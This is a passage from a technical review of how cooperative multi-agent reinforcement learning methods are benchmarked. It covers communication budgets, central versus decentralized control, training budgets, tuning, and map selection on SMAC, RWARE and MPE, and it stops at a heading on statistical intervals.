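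3. It keeps the few teammates whose views it seems to reconstruct best, and gives most weight to those that matter most to its own decision.

Wu and colleagues compared AIM, whose agents do not send messages, with MAIC and T2MAC, two methods in which teammates learn to communicate. AIM won more battles than either on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, corridor and 6h_vs_8z. Wu and colleagues conclude that communication has a negligible effect on decisions when agents are close together. On SMACv2, where units start further apart, AIM still matched or beat the communication methods.

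These results are good evidence that two particular protocols help little on standard SMAC maps, but weaker evidence that communication in general can't help much. AIM won 67.6% of its battles on 6h_vs_8z, while Yu and colleagues' MAPPO agents won 88% there without communicating. Both the communicating and non-communicating teams in this experiment fell well short of that result, so their ranking probably depends more on training than on the information the agents had. A more direct test would give AIM's agents their teammates' real observations instead of reconstructed ones.

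### Messages under a budget

Many methods for learned communication let every agent send a list of real numbers to all its teammates at every step. Digital links carry a limited number of bits, so Li and Zhang (2024), in *Context-aware Communication for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested communication with a fixed limit on the bits each link between two agents can carry per step.

The CACOM protocol uses two rounds of messages. In a warehouse, robot 1 might first broadcast a few bits meaning that it is empty and near the left wall. Each of the other robots then decides whether it has useful information for robot 1 and, if so, sends a longer reply tailored to robot 1. CACOM turns messages into bits by rounding each number to one of a fixed number of levels, and it learns how far apart the levels should be. It also learns when a reply is worth sending by comparing the team's estimated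 value when the receiver acts with the reply and without it.

In SMAC, the budget was two bits per link for each action an agent has. An agent in 27m_vs_30m has 36 actions, so each link could carry 72 bits per step. If each of the 27 agents can write to its 26 teammates, there are 702 links and the team can send about 50,000 bits per step. CACOM used 67% of this budget on that map because its agents skipped about half of the replies.

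Li and Zhang compared CACOM with QMIX, whose agents don't communicate, and with three other communication methods on four hard maps. CACOM did best overall. On at least two of the maps, most of the other communication methods did worse than QMIX. CACOM also did worse than QMIX when Li and Zhang cut its replies to very few bits.

A team that does worse with messages than without them has a training problem, since it could have ignored them. Messages add inputs and extra networks that the agents have to learn to use, and a message too short to be informative is mostly noise. The comparison was also harder for some methods than for others. MAIC was designed to send unrounded numbers, so Li and Zhang had to add rounding to fit it into the budget. Their results show how CACOM and these other methods perform on a tight budget, but not how much the best possible protocol would gain from the same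 number of bits.

Messages helped more in MPE. With budgets of 24 bits per link in Predator-Prey and 32 in Spread, most communicating methods beat MADDPG, in which agents send no messages. Li and Zhang also repeated Predator-Prey with 16, 24 and 32 bits, and CACOM's lead over the other methods was larger when the budget was small. But these were not the standard MPE scenarios.

### Altering a testbed so that messages matter

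In the usual version of Spread, every agent sees every position, so messages add almost no information. Li and Zhang used a version with eight agents and eight landmarks in which each agent observes only four of each. An agent may then need a teammate to tell it about a vacant landmark on the far side of the plane.

Wu and colleagues instead limited sight by distance, giving MPE agents a view radius of 0.8 in Predator-Prey and in the version of Adversary they call Physical Deception. MPE agents normally start inside a square two units wide. With this radius, an agent in the middle of the square sees half of it, and an agent in a corner sees an eighth. They did this to test AIM's reconstruction of teammates' views, which is of little use when every agent sees everything.

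Separate agents can still cover every landmark in Xu and colleagues' version of Spread, which hides teammates altogether. Each agent receives the landmarks in a fixed order, along with its own identity, so the team can learn during training to send agent 1 to landmark 1, agent 2 to landmark 2, and so on. The agents do lose the chance to choose the assignment with the shortest journeys and to steer around each other.

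Researchers can make the same kind of change in SMAC by shortening the sight range, but the action mask would still reveal which enemies are within shooting distance. With a sight range of three, an agent's observation would omit an enemy at a distance of five, but its mask would still list that enemy as a possible target. Hiding such enemies also requires removing the mask, as Ellis and colleagues did in their EPO challenge.

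The SMAC-Comm maps make communication useful by giving some units information that other units need. In 1o_2r_vs_4r, the team has one Overseer, a flying scout that cannot attack, and two Roaches, which can. The Overseer starts beside four enemy Reapers at a random place on the map, and the Roaches start at another random place. The team wins if the Roaches find and kill the Reapers. At the start, only the Overseer can see where the Roaches need to go, and the Roaches cannot learn the route in advance because the starting places change in every battle. A ten-bit message, enough to name one square of a 32-by-32 grid, would start them in the right direction. The Roaches can also search the map without messages, so the value of communication here is the win rate with messages minus the win rate of a well-trained team that searches without them.

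Altering a testbed in this way is fair when the claim is about the altered condition, for example that a method helps agents that cannot see each other. It misleads if readers take the result as a score on the original testbed. A method's designers can also choose the view radius at which it looks best.

Researchers can reduce this risk by reporting the standard version alongside the altered one, retuning every competing method for the new conditions, and varying the restriction instead of choosing one value. Li and Zhang's three budgets in Predator-Prey show where CACOM's advantage is largest, which a single budget could not have shown. Wu and colleagues report one radius, and Xu and colleagues report Spread only with teammates hidden, so their results do not show how quickly the advantage disappears as agents see more.

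Jo and colleagues extend QMIX so that agents exchange messages during training but can be evaluated without them in environments that do not require communication. Where communication is critical, the agents keep sending messages during evaluation. Scores from evaluation without messages can be compared with QMIX's, and readers can see which results depend on messages.

### Agents that choose in turn

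Central control removes the communication budget and lets agents share everything. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning is A Sequence Modeling Problem* (Wen, Kuba and colleagues, 2022) introduces the Multi-Agent Transformer (MAT), which treats the team as a sequence, much as a language model treats a sentence. Its encoder reads all the agents' observations and relates them to each other. Its decoder then picks actions one agent at a time, so each action depends on all the observations and on the actions already chosen for earlier agents.

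Choosing in turn helps the team coordinate, as the Climb Game shows. Agents that choose at the same time learn to avoid the first action, even though the best joint action includes it. If agent 2 instead sees agent 1's choice before it moves, it soon learns the best reply to each action, which earns 11, 7 or 6. The first action is then worth 11 to agent 1, so the agents settle on the best outcome.

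MAT's training relies on a theorem that extends this idea to any team. The advantage of a joint action is how much better it is than the team's average behaviour. The theorem shows that this equals the sum of the agents' individual advantages, each measured given the choices of the agents before it. So if every agent in turn picks an action with a positive advantage, the joint action also has a positive advantage.

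Sable, the controller from Mahjoub and colleagues, also chooses actions one agent at a time. It replaces the transformer's attention with retention, which can carry a compact summary from step to step while older information gradually fades. This gives Sable a memory of earlier observations, whereas MAT works from the current step.

#### MAT on SMAC

MAT's advantages over a method like MAPPO are its different network and the extra information it has when it acts. To make the comparison with CTDE methods fair, Wen and colleagues added MAT-Dec, which keeps MAT's encoder for training but gives each agent its own decentralized policy. The table shows win rates on six of their 15 SMAC maps.

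| SMAC map | MAT (central control) | MAT-Dec (separate agents) | MAPPO (separate agents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3s5z | 100% | 100% | 72.5% |
| 25m | 100% | 86.9% | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 90.6% | 83.1% | 88.2% |
| 27m_vs_30m | 100% | 95.3% | 93.1% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 98.8% | 93.8% | 88.4% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 96.5% | 85.3% | 84.3% |

MAT won at least as often as MAT-Dec on all 15 maps, with a median gap of 2.6 percentage points. The largest gap, 13.1 points, was on 25m, where MAPPO, whose agents act separately, won every battle. MAT-Dec's shortfall on that map is therefore a training problem and is not evidence about decentralized execution.

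The same reasoning applies to the other maps. Wen and colleagues ran four methods with separate agents: MAT-Dec, MAPPO, QMIX and HAPPO, a relative of MAPPO that updates the agents one after another. The best of the four equalled MAT on seven maps, and MAT led by more than five points only on 3s5z_vs_3s6z, where the gap was 11.2. Taking the best of four results slightly favours the decentralized methods, since some results will be high by luck. MAT also won 100% of its battles on 11 of the 15 maps, which left it no room to pull further ahead there.

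#### MAT on RWARE and SMAX

Daniel and colleagues compared MAT with MAPPO on the JAX versions of RWARE and SMAC (the latter is called SMAX). They trained both for 20 million steps with ten seeds per task. RWARE scores are deliveries per episode, and SMAX scores are returns with a maximum of 2.

| Task | MAPPO | MAT |
|---|---|---|
| RWARE tiny, 2 robots | 10.6 | 17.3 |
| RWARE tiny, 4 robots | 25.5 | 28.3 |
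| RWARE small, 4 robots | 11.2 | 18.6 |
| SMAX 3s5z | 1.980 | 1.997 |
| SMAX 10m_vs_11m | 1.317 | 1.867 |
| SMACv2-style, 5 units | 1.697 | 1.788 |
| SMACv2-style, 10 units | 1.770 | 1.635 |
| SMACv2-style, 20 units | 1.526 | 1.490 |

MAT's lead on 3s5z is less than 1% because both methods are at the ceiling. RWARE has no such ceiling, and MAT's lead there reaches 66% in the small warehouse. This version of RWARE ends the episode after a crash, which may contribute to the lead because a controller that sees all the robots can avoid crashes more easily.

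MAPPO beat MAT on the two larger SMACv2-style maps, although MAPPO's agents see only their own surroundings. MAT must therefore have fallen further short of its potential than MAPPO did. The results for two robots also vary a lot. MAPPO's confidence interval in the tiny warehouse runs from 4.4 to 16.7 deliveries, which suggests that some of its ten runs hardly learned the task.

### A controller that adds a team average

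The central controller from Xu and colleagues changes an ordinary decentralized method as little as possible. A normal layer of a policy network turns agent *i*'s input x_i into an output v(x_i). In the central version, the layer also uses the average input of the whole team:

output_i = v(x_i) + tanh( w( average of x_1, …, x_n ) )

Here v and w are small networks that all agents share. The tanh keeps the team's part between −1 and 1, so an agent's own observation usually counts for more. The network has the same form for any number of agents. If two agents swap places in the list, their outputs swap too, which is the "permutation equivariance" in the method's name.

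Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of pooled observations with two warehouse robots. Robot A can fetch either of two shelves, and the better choice depends on where robot B is. If A cannot see B, it has to make the same choice wherever B is, so it will sometimes go for the wrong shelf. With pooled observations, A's choice can depend on B's position.

Averaging obscures which agent observed what. The network's layers average learned features as well as raw observations, which recovers some of this detail, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the network cannot represent every policy of this kind. The scores therefore probably understate what full central control could achieve.

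They put this network into QMIX, QPLEX, MAPPO and MAA2C while keeping each method's training procedure and settings. The table compares the original and central versions of QMIX and QPLEX, using the best of five runs for each.

| Scenario | QMIX | Central QMIX | QPLEX | Central QPLEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMAC 6h_vs_8z | 42.8% | 61.3% | 0% | 57.5% |
| SMAC 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 65.9% | 75.9% | 77.5% | 84.4% |
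| SMAC corridor | 93.1% | 98.1% | 82.5% | 96.3% |
| SMAC 27m_vs_30m | 99.4% | 97.8% | 99.4% | 97.5% |
| RWARE tiny, 4 robots, hard setting | 21.5 | 27.4 | 23.2 | 44.6 |
| RWARE small, 4 robots, hard setting | 3.6 | 5.9 | 3.8 | 16.5 |
| MPE Spread, 4 agents, teammates hidden | −833 | −733 | −893 | −725 |
| MPE Spread, 8 agents, teammates hidden | −6,425 | −5,992 | −6,424 | −5,466 |

The central versions did better everywhere except on 27m_vs_30m, where all four teams won nearly every battle, though the central versions still learned faster early on. The gains are most striking in RWARE, where pooled observations have an obvious use. On the hard setting, only two shelves are requested at a time, and a controller that receives all four robots' observations has four times as many chances to detect one.

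Some of the gain comes from easier training. QPLEX won no battles on 6h_vs_8z, but MAT-Dec's separate agents won 93.8% of theirs, so decentralized execution cannot explain QPLEX's zero. Easier training also explains some of the gain in the warehouse. Xu and colleagues report gains of more than 200% for QPLEX and MAPPO in the tiny warehouse, averaged over all five runs. QPLEX's gain is 92% when only the best runs are compared, so the original method probably had some runs that went badly wrong and lowered its average.

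Xu and colleagues also argue that the central network's advantage in Spread grows with the number of agents. For QPLEX, the gap in return widened from 169 with four agents to 958 with eight, but the returns also became about seven times more negative. As a share of the original method's return, the gap narrowed from 19% to 15%, so whether the claim holds depends on how one measures the advantage.

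The design of the network matters even when the information is the same. Xu and colleagues trained a second central version of QMIX that fed all the observations, joined into one long list, to an ordinary network. It did worse than the averaging network with four, five and eight agents, though both received all the observations. Central control can therefore do worse than separate agents on a testbed simply because its network is poorly designed.

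To check whether the pooled observations mattered, they plotted the situations in which QPLEX robots turned left or right. When they plotted each robot's own observation, left and right turns separated fairly cleanly for both the original and the central policy. When they added the team's average observation, the original policy's left and right turns overlapped more. They infer that the average contains information a robot needs. But the original policy never receives the average, so adding it to the plot could increase the overlap even if it were irrelevant to the robot's best move.

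### Learning from a central controller, then acting alone

If a central controller is easier to train, separate agents might learn by copying it. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) uses a small example to show why this can fail. Three agents see the target number 10, and each names a whole number at the same time. They succeed if their numbers add up to the target.

- Three agents with the same rule might all name 3, for a total of 9. Each then sees that the total was too low and moves up to 4, which gives 12. None of them can tell which one should change.
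- A central controller picks the numbers in turn. After a 4 and a 3, it picks another 3.
- A central controller can also vary its play. The first number is 3 or 4 at random, the second is always 3, and the third is whatever makes the total 10. This always succeeds.

Separate agents that copy the varied version each learn how often the controller used each number, but not which numbers it used together. The first and third agents each name 3 or 4 at random, so the total is right only half the time. Decentralized execution does not cause this loss, because all three agents know the target and would always succeed with the fixed choice of 4, 3 and 3.

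Li and colleagues' method, MAGPO, therefore prevents the controller from learning tricks that separate agents cannot copy. It repeats four steps:

1. The central controller, called the guide, plays the task and gathers experience.
2. The algorithm improves the guide with a PPO-style update.
3. The separate policies learn to imitate the guide, and also learn directly from the rewards.
4. The algorithm pulls the guide back towards the separate policies.

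A setting called δ controls how far the guide can move from the separate policy. With δ = 2, if the separate policy takes an action with probability 0.3, the guide can take it with a probability between 0.15 and 0.6 before the algorithm corrects it. After training, each agent acts on its own observations, without the guide.

Li and colleagues compared MAGPO with MAT, Sable, MAPPO, HAPPO and plain copying on 43 tasks, using Sable as the guide. MAGPO beat every other method with separate agents on 32 of them. The table shows how often the better of the two central controllers beat the best method with separate agents, with scores rounded to two decimal places.

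| Suite | Tasks | Central control higher | Tie | Separate agents higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RWARE | 15 | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| SMAX | 10 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| MPE Spread | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Level-Based Foraging | 7 | 0 | 5 | 2 |
| Connector | 4 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| CoordSum | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| All | 43 | 15 | 9 | 19 |

Decentralized methods did at least as well as central control on 28 of the 43 tasks. However, many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs, and the count compares the best of four decentralized methods with the best of only two central ones.

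The warehouse results help separate the effect of better training from the effect of shared information. With two robots in the tiny warehouse, MAPPO made 12.3 deliveries, MAT 17.1 and MAGPO 19.7. Robots that act separately can therefore outperform MAT there, so MAT's lead over MAPPO in Daniel and colleagues' results, 17.3 to 10.6, is not evidence that robots need central control. With four robots in the small warehouse, MAPPO scored 10.5, MAGPO 15.1 and MAT 18.3. MAGPO's better training closed 59% of the gap between MAPPO and MAT. The remaining gap of 3.2 is an upper limit on how much the robots lost by acting separately, since even better training might close more of it.

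Sable's largest lead over MAGPO came with four robots in the tiny warehouse, where it made 43.6 deliveries to MAGPO's 31.0. This is the strongest evidence for central control in Li and colleagues' warehouse results. MAGPO's separate agents also learned from Sable, which makes it harder to blame the gap on poor training, though agents trained by plain copying made only 14.4 deliveries.

Central control fails most clearly in CoordSum, which Li and colleagues built to extend the sum-to-ten example. The target total changes over 100 steps. A correct total earns 2 points, or 1 if an opponent guesses the first agent's number from its past choices. With five agents, MAGPO scored 158 and MAPPO 143, while the central controllers MAT and Sable scored 87 and 48. Every agent sees the same target and step count, so separate agents are at no disadvantage. The best central controller would score at least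 158, so Sable fell at least 110 points short.

Sable also led on all three sizes of Spread, scoring −4.9 against MAGPO's −6.1 with three agents. If the agents can see every position, as in the usual version, this lead must also come from training.

### Who labels the difference in information?

A table that ranks MAT above MAPPO compares agents that see everything with agents that see only their own surroundings. Readers need to know this, but some papers make it clearer than others.

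Li and colleagues mark central controllers with dashed lines in their charts and identify the best decentralized score separately. They note that central methods fall short wherever agents must act on their own observations. Xu and colleagues' paper is about this difference. Wu and colleagues identify MAIC and T2MAC as communication-based. Li and Zhang state their communication budget in bits and describe QMIX as communication-free.

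Wen and colleagues address the issue by adding MAT-Dec, but they also present MAT as superior to MAPPO and HAPPO without repeating the qualification. Daniel and colleagues describe MAPPO as a CTDE method and explain that MAT's agents use everyone's observations, but their results table highlights the highest score on each task without separating the two kinds of method. A reader who looks only at the table would conclude that MAT is a better algorithm for the same problem, when it is solving an easier one.

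### What a price on communication would change

Argument B first requires central control to outperform separate agents on the testbeds. It usually does in RWARE, sometimes by a large margin. On SMAC and SMAX, it mostly matches the best separate agents, and on the SMACv2-style maps it sometimes loses to them. The premise therefore holds only in some scenarios.

The argument also requires the scores to reflect the communication and computing that central control needs, and none of these scores do. The simulator waits for every agent's action before it moves anything, so a slow controller scores the same as a fast one. Every observation arrives without delay and every command gets through. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that mainstream benchmarks underrepresent communication and synchronization, and call for benchmarks that limit communication or each agent's computing power. They also point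 out that central control reduces the computing done on each robot, since robots that take orders from a central computer do not each need to run their own network.

Their overhead measurements cover only training. The central versions took 7% to 22% longer to train on four SMAC maps, but we can infer little from this about the overhead of running the controller in a warehouse.

The published scores allow a rough estimate of how large a communication delay or penalty would reverse a ranking. In the tiny warehouse with four robots, Sable made 43.6 deliveries in 500 steps and MAGPO made 31.0. If waiting for messages made every step of Sable's centrally controlled team 40% longer, the two teams would make the same number of deliveries per hour. With two robots, Sable led 21.2 to 19.7, and a delay of about 7% per step would erase that lead. Four robots that report at every step send 2,000 reports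 per episode, so a penalty of 0.0063 deliveries per report would also cancel Sable's lead in the four-robot task.

Bandwidth limits alone would hardly affect central control in these simulations, because the observations are so small. A warehouse robot's observation is 69 yes-or-no values and two coordinates, which fit into about 77 bits in the tiny warehouse. Four robots would send a little over 300 bits per step, and the controller would return a few bits to each. Li and Zhang's budget for ten predators, 24 bits on each of 90 links, allows 2,160 bits. A real robot with a camera produces far more data, so a limit that has little effect in RWARE could be severe in an actual warehouse.

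Li and Zhang's experiments limit bandwidth, but the comparisons of separate agents with MAT, Sable, and Xu and colleagues' controller report no tests with delayed or lost messages. Researchers have studied such conditions for other methods. Wu and colleagues cite *CoDe* (2025), a method designed to tolerate delays, and earlier research on noisy channels and on attackers who tamper with messages.

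Adding a fixed delay to RWARE might be a weak test, because the controller gives every robot its orders and the robots' movements follow from them almost without chance. A controller whose information is one step old could still work out where all the robots are, and would be late only in learning about newly requested shelves. Lost messages would do more damage, because a robot that misses an order is no longer where the controller expects it, and under the JAX version's collision rule one such mistake can end the episode. Delay should matter more in SMAC, since the controller does not command the enemy, and a Stalker that retreats one step late may already have taken the hit.

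## Training budgets, tuning and the choice of scenarios

In Papoudakis and colleagues' warehouse experiments, MAPPO trained for 40 million steps and QMIX for 4 million. Argument A holds only if both methods in a comparison are trained and tuned equally well, so it matters whether such a difference is fair. Researchers also choose which scenarios to run and how to summarize the scores, and these choices can change a ranking even when every training run is sound.

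### Steps and hours

Papoudakis and colleagues gave on-policy methods ten times as many steps as off-policy methods: 40 million against 4 million in SMAC and RWARE, and 20 million against 2 million in MPE. On-policy methods do not replay old steps, so they need more steps but less computation per step. Papoudakis and colleagues argue that the adjustment is fair because on-policy methods are not generally slower when the simulator is reasonably fast.

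IPPO and MAPPO had equal budgets because both are on-policy. IQL, VDN and QMIX also had equal budgets because all three are off-policy. The tenfold rule affects comparisons between the two groups, such as IPPO against QMIX, where an independent learner gets ten times the training budget of a method that trains with shared information.

Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, trained all 11 methods for the same number of steps, which was 40 million in RWARE. The table shows deliveries per episode for four robots in the tiny warehouse under the two rules. CDS extends QPLEX to encourage agents to behave differently from each other.

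| Method | Tenfold rule, standard setting | Equal steps, hard setting | Average RWARE training time with equal steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| IQL | 0.7 (4 million steps) | Not tested | Not tested |
| VDN | 0.8 (4 million steps) | Not tested | Not tested |
| QMIX | 0.3 (4 million steps) | 0.0 (40 million steps) | 46 hours |
| QPLEX | Not tested | 11.7 (40 million steps) | 65 hours |
| CDS | Not tested | 27.4 (40 million steps) | 74 hours |
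| MAA2C | 32.5 (40 million steps) | 6.9 (40 million steps) | 9 hours |
| MAPPO | 49.4 (40 million steps) | 17.1 (40 million steps) | 12 hours |

QMIX failed under both training-budget rules, but the equal-steps study also used RWARE's hard setting, where rewards are rarer. Because the two studies differed in both budget and difficulty, they cannot show how QMIX would perform in the standard warehouse with 40 million steps.

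These results show that value-based methods can learn in a warehouse with rare rewards. Papadopoulos and colleagues point out that this contradicts the earlier conclusion that methods like QMIX need dense rewards. QPLEX's result is uncertain, at 11.7 ± 10.8. CDS made more deliveries than MAPPO, although their intervals overlap. The best of Xu and colleagues' five QMIX runs made 21.5 deliveries in the same hard scenario, so QMIX can learn it too, and its score of zero is probably due partly to its settings or to unlucky runs.

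Neither equal steps nor a tenfold allowance for MAPPO equalizes computing time. With equal steps, QMIX took almost four times as long as MAPPO. If time grows in proportion to steps, QMIX would need less than 5 hours for 4 million steps, while MAPPO needs 12 hours for 40 million. In those 12 hours, QMIX could train for about 10 million steps. Giving MAPPO four times as many steps as QMIX would therefore come closer to equal time in RWARE than giving it ten times as many or the same number. The ratio would differ in SMAC, where the slow StarCraft engine makes extra steps take longer.

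The right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. A physical robot takes the same time to carry out a step whichever method controls it, so equal steps would suit a team that learns in a real warehouse. For a team that trains in a simulator, computing time matters more. Either way, comparing methods at a single stopping point can mislead. In *Dispelling the Mirage of Progress in Offline MARL*, Formanek, Tilbury and colleagues (2024) trained two methods on recorded battles from SMAC's 8m map. A version of QMIX was ahead after 25,000 training updates, but simple imitation of the recorded play was ahead after 50,000.

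### Tuning on one scenario

Every method has settings, called hyperparameters, that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate and network size. Papoudakis and colleagues tuned each method on one scenario per testbed: Speaker-Listener for MPE, 3s5z for SMAC, and the tiny warehouse with four robots for RWARE. They trained each combination of settings with three seeds, picked the one with the highest return, and used it for every other scenario in the testbed.

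This treats the methods alike, but a method whose best settings vary between warehouses will look stronger in the tiny warehouse with four robots, where the settings were tuned, than in the other two. MAPPO had its largest lead over IPPO in that scenario, so tuning could explain part of the pattern across team sizes. Picking the best of many combinations of settings on only three seeds also rewards lucky runs.

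The choice of 3s5z is also a problem because settings that work well there may not suit maps where agents have to react to what they see or remember it. Ellis and colleagues' open-loop agents played 3s5z as well as agents with full observations did.

Tuning can change scores more than the choice of method does. Hu, Harding and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Implementation Tricks and Monotonicity Constraint in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, noticed that several successors to QMIX came with changes to the code that had nothing to do with their main ideas. They tried such changes on QMIX itself:

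- Replacing the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the network's weights, raised the win rate on corridor by 100 percentage points when the simulator ran several battles in parallel.
- Stretching the period in which agents gradually reduce their random exploration from 100,000 to 500,000 steps raised the win rate on 6h_vs_8z by 38%. Stretching it to a million steps made training collapse.
- Widening the network from 64 to 256 units raised the win rate on 3s5z_vs_3s6z by 18%.

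They then tuned QMIX separately for each map. Finally, they gave QMIX, VDN and several of QMIX's successors the same search over settings. The table shows win rates on five of the maps.

| SMAC map | QMIX before tuning | QMIX tuned for each map | QMIX, same search for all | VDN, same search for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| corridor | 0% | 100% | 100% | 98% |
| 6h_vs_8z | 0% | 93% | 84% | 87% |
| 3s5z_vs_3s6z | 3% | 93% | 75% | 43% |
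| 27m_vs_30m | 56% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 5m_vs_6m | 84% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

With the same hyperparameter search, QMIX had a higher average score than every successor, although the papers introducing those successors had reported that they beat QMIX. A new method that beats an untuned QMIX on the SMAC map corridor may therefore lead only because of tuning. Tuning each map separately also has a weakness, because researchers choose the settings on the same battles they use for the final score.

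Studies of other tasks also find that settings and implementation choices can have large effects. Li, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ran more than 82,000 experiments on robot hands, drones, traffic control and power grids. In 9 of 18 tasks, the settings influenced the results more than the choice among MADDPG, MAPPO and HAPPO did. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, built 22 variants of one IPPO-based method for the cooperative card game Yokai, differing only in network type, settings and coding details. Half of them failed to reach a basic level of competence.

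A comparison without tuning can still favor some methods. Papadopoulos and colleagues used default settings for the older methods and, for the newer ones, the settings their designers recommended for challenging tasks. QPLEX's designers, for instance, had tested it on SMAC, so the RWARE results partly measure how well settings for StarCraft battles work in the warehouse. Papadopoulos and colleagues report that tuning had no significant effect in preliminary runs, but Cardei and colleagues, who also used library defaults, got about a tenth of the tuned MAPPO score with four robots in the tiny warehouse.

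A fairer procedure would give each method the same tuning budget, choose the settings on one set of scenarios and report scores on another. Comparing these scores with those from settings tuned for each scenario would show how much a method depends on tuning.

### Six maps instead of fourteen

SMAC's designers did not recommend a fixed subset of maps, and running all of them takes a lot of compute. *Towards a Standardised Performance Evaluation Protocol for Cooperative MARL* (Gorsane, Mahjoub and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 75 papers published between 2016 and 2022. Of these, 37 used SMAC, 33 used MPE, and 13 used only SMAC. Most SMAC papers reported results on only a few maps, and half of the SMAC maps in the review appeared in only one or two papers.

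To find out how much the selection can matter, Gorsane and colleagues reanalysed the data that Samvelyan and colleagues had published with SMAC, which covered five training runs per method on 14 maps. Across all 14 maps, QMIX was clearly better than VDN. *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a paper by QMIX's designers, had also reported that QMIX improved on VDN's final performance. Gorsane and colleagues then kept only two easy, two medium and two hard maps, a typical selection. On these six, QMIX and VDN performed equally well, and VDN learned faster.

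The six maps were 5m_vs_6m, 3s_vs_5z, 2s_vs_1sc, bane_vs_bane, corridor and 6h_vs_8z. According to Hu and colleagues, neither method won a battle on corridor or 6h_vs_8z in the original experiments, so the methods' win rates could differ on at most four of the six maps.

Gorsane and colleagues present a selection of six of the 14 maps that changes the conclusion. This shows that a reasonable-looking selection can erase a lead, but not how often it does. The same data could be used to measure that, by calculating the ranking for all 3,003 possible six-map selections.

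Hu and colleagues' tuned results also depend on the choice of maps. Across their nine SMAC maps, QMIX's win rates total 35 percentage points more than VDN's, and 32 of those points come from 3s5z_vs_3s6z. Without that map, QMIX's average lead is less than half a point. QMIX uses the global state in training and VDN does not, so anyone who treats QMIX's lead as evidence that this information helps is relying mostly on one map.

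The choice of testbed can matter as much as the choice of map. Papadopoulos and colleagues tested three methods, EOI, EMC and MASER, that add incentives to explore and had achieved leading results on SMAC or a football simulator. All three did worse than standard methods on most of the cooperative tasks. In RWARE, where exploration is the main difficulty, MASER made almost no deliveries, and EMC made fewer than two per episode after an average of 19 days of training.

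### What papers report and leave out

QMIX's reported scores on the same map also vary widely between papers. Gorsane and colleagues examined results on the MMM2 map and found that the version of SMAC and the length of training explained some of the variation, but large differences remained between papers that matched on both. They conclude that unreported details of the code or the evaluation must account for some of the rest. Copying a baseline's score from an earlier paper is therefore risky even when the map and the number of training steps are the same.

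Many papers left out information that readers need to judge such differences. Of the 75 papers, 26 gave no measure of the spread between runs, 22 did not state the number of runs, and 49 did not state the number of test episodes at each evaluation. Only one used a statistical test. Some practices improved, including greater use of experiments that remove one component of a method at a time to find what causes its gains.

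By 2021, the best reported win rate was at or near 100% on most of the 14 popular SMAC maps, and still 80 to 90% on only a few. Gorsane and colleagues ask whether the field had overfitted to SMAC, meaning that researchers had adapted their methods to its particular battles. High scores alone don't show this, because better methods would also raise them. But when methods all score near 100% on a map, they are effectively tied, so the map can't show whether decentralization lowers performance.

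Singh, Mahjoub and colleagues (2023), in *How much can change in a year?*, repeated the review with 29 papers from April to December 2022. QMIX's scores still varied widely except on easy maps, and about a third of papers still gave no measure of spread. The share of papers that reported basic details of their evaluation fell from 75% in 2021 to 63%. Papers improved by using fewer easy SMAC maps, but RWARE remained rare. Independent learners also appeared less often as baselines, and without them a paper cannot measure the benefit of centralized training.

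Formanek and colleagues (2024) examined five papers on learning from recorded play and found no SMAC map that all five had used. Each paper compared its method with a multi-agent version of the same single-agent algorithm, but the versions differed, and some papers barely described theirs. Formanek and colleagues then ran simple, carefully implemented methods on 47 of the original datasets, and the best of these methods matched or beat the best published result on 35.

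For SMAC, the simple methods were imitation and independent Q-learning, which don't use the global state. The comparison slightly favours them because it takes the better of the two on each dataset. A 2026 textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, still calls evaluation in this field "fragile" and warns that a particular map, team size, reward, coding detail or seed can make a method look strong.

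### A standard protocol

Gorsane and colleagues propose a default procedure for comparing methods:

1. Train off-policy methods for 2 million steps and on-policy methods for 20 million, with ten independent runs each.
2. Pause every 10,000 steps and play 32 test episodes. Record the return, and also any score specific to the testbed, such as the win rate.
3. Take the best policy found during training and test it again on 320 episodes.
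4. Rescale the returns on each scenario so that the worst method gets 0 and the best gets 1, then combine the scenarios using the statistics described below.
5. Publish the settings, the code and the raw scores of every run.

They also ask researchers to tune every method with the same computing budget, and testbed designers to specify a compulsory set of scenarios. Only 2 of the 75 papers had followed the tenfold rule with these budgets, so the procedure would have changed common practice considerably.

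The retest in step 3 corrects for luck. Suppose a team's true win rate stays at 50% for 2 million training steps. Its score in a test of 32 battles will typically be off by about nine percentage points, and its best score in 200 such tests will usually be above 70%. A fresh test of 320 battles is typically off by only about three points, and it does not favour policies that were lucky the first time.

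Step 4 makes a method's score depend on the other methods in the comparison. If three methods earn returns of 15, 17 and 18 on a map, the method with 17 scores 0.67. If a fourth method with a return of 0 is added, the method with 17 now scores 0.94. Adding a weak method therefore makes the others look more alike, which matters when a paper's argument relies on a tie.

#### Averages that resist outliers

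The protocol takes its statistical methods from Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues' *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021). They trained five single-agent methods 100 times each on 26 Atari games and checked what researchers would have concluded from only a few runs. Small samples often gave misleading results, and the published results had probably ranked two of the methods in the wrong order.

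They recommend the **interquartile mean**, which is the average of the middle half of the scores. To calculate it, sort the scores, discard the lowest quarter and the highest quarter, and average the rest. Take eight runs that score 0, 10, 10, 10, 10, 20, 20 and 100:

- The ordinary mean is 180 / 8 = 22.5, which is higher than seven of the eight scores.
- The interquartile mean drops 0 and 10 from the bottom and 20 and 100 from the top, which leaves 10, 10, 10 and 20, with an average of 12.5.

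If the best run had scored 1,000 instead of 100, the mean would be 135 and the interquartile mean would still be 12.5. The median also resists outliers, but it uses only the middle of the ranking, so it varies more from one experiment to the next. Agarwal and colleagues found that reliably detecting a 10% improvement with the median took about 100 runs.

#### Intervals and probabilities

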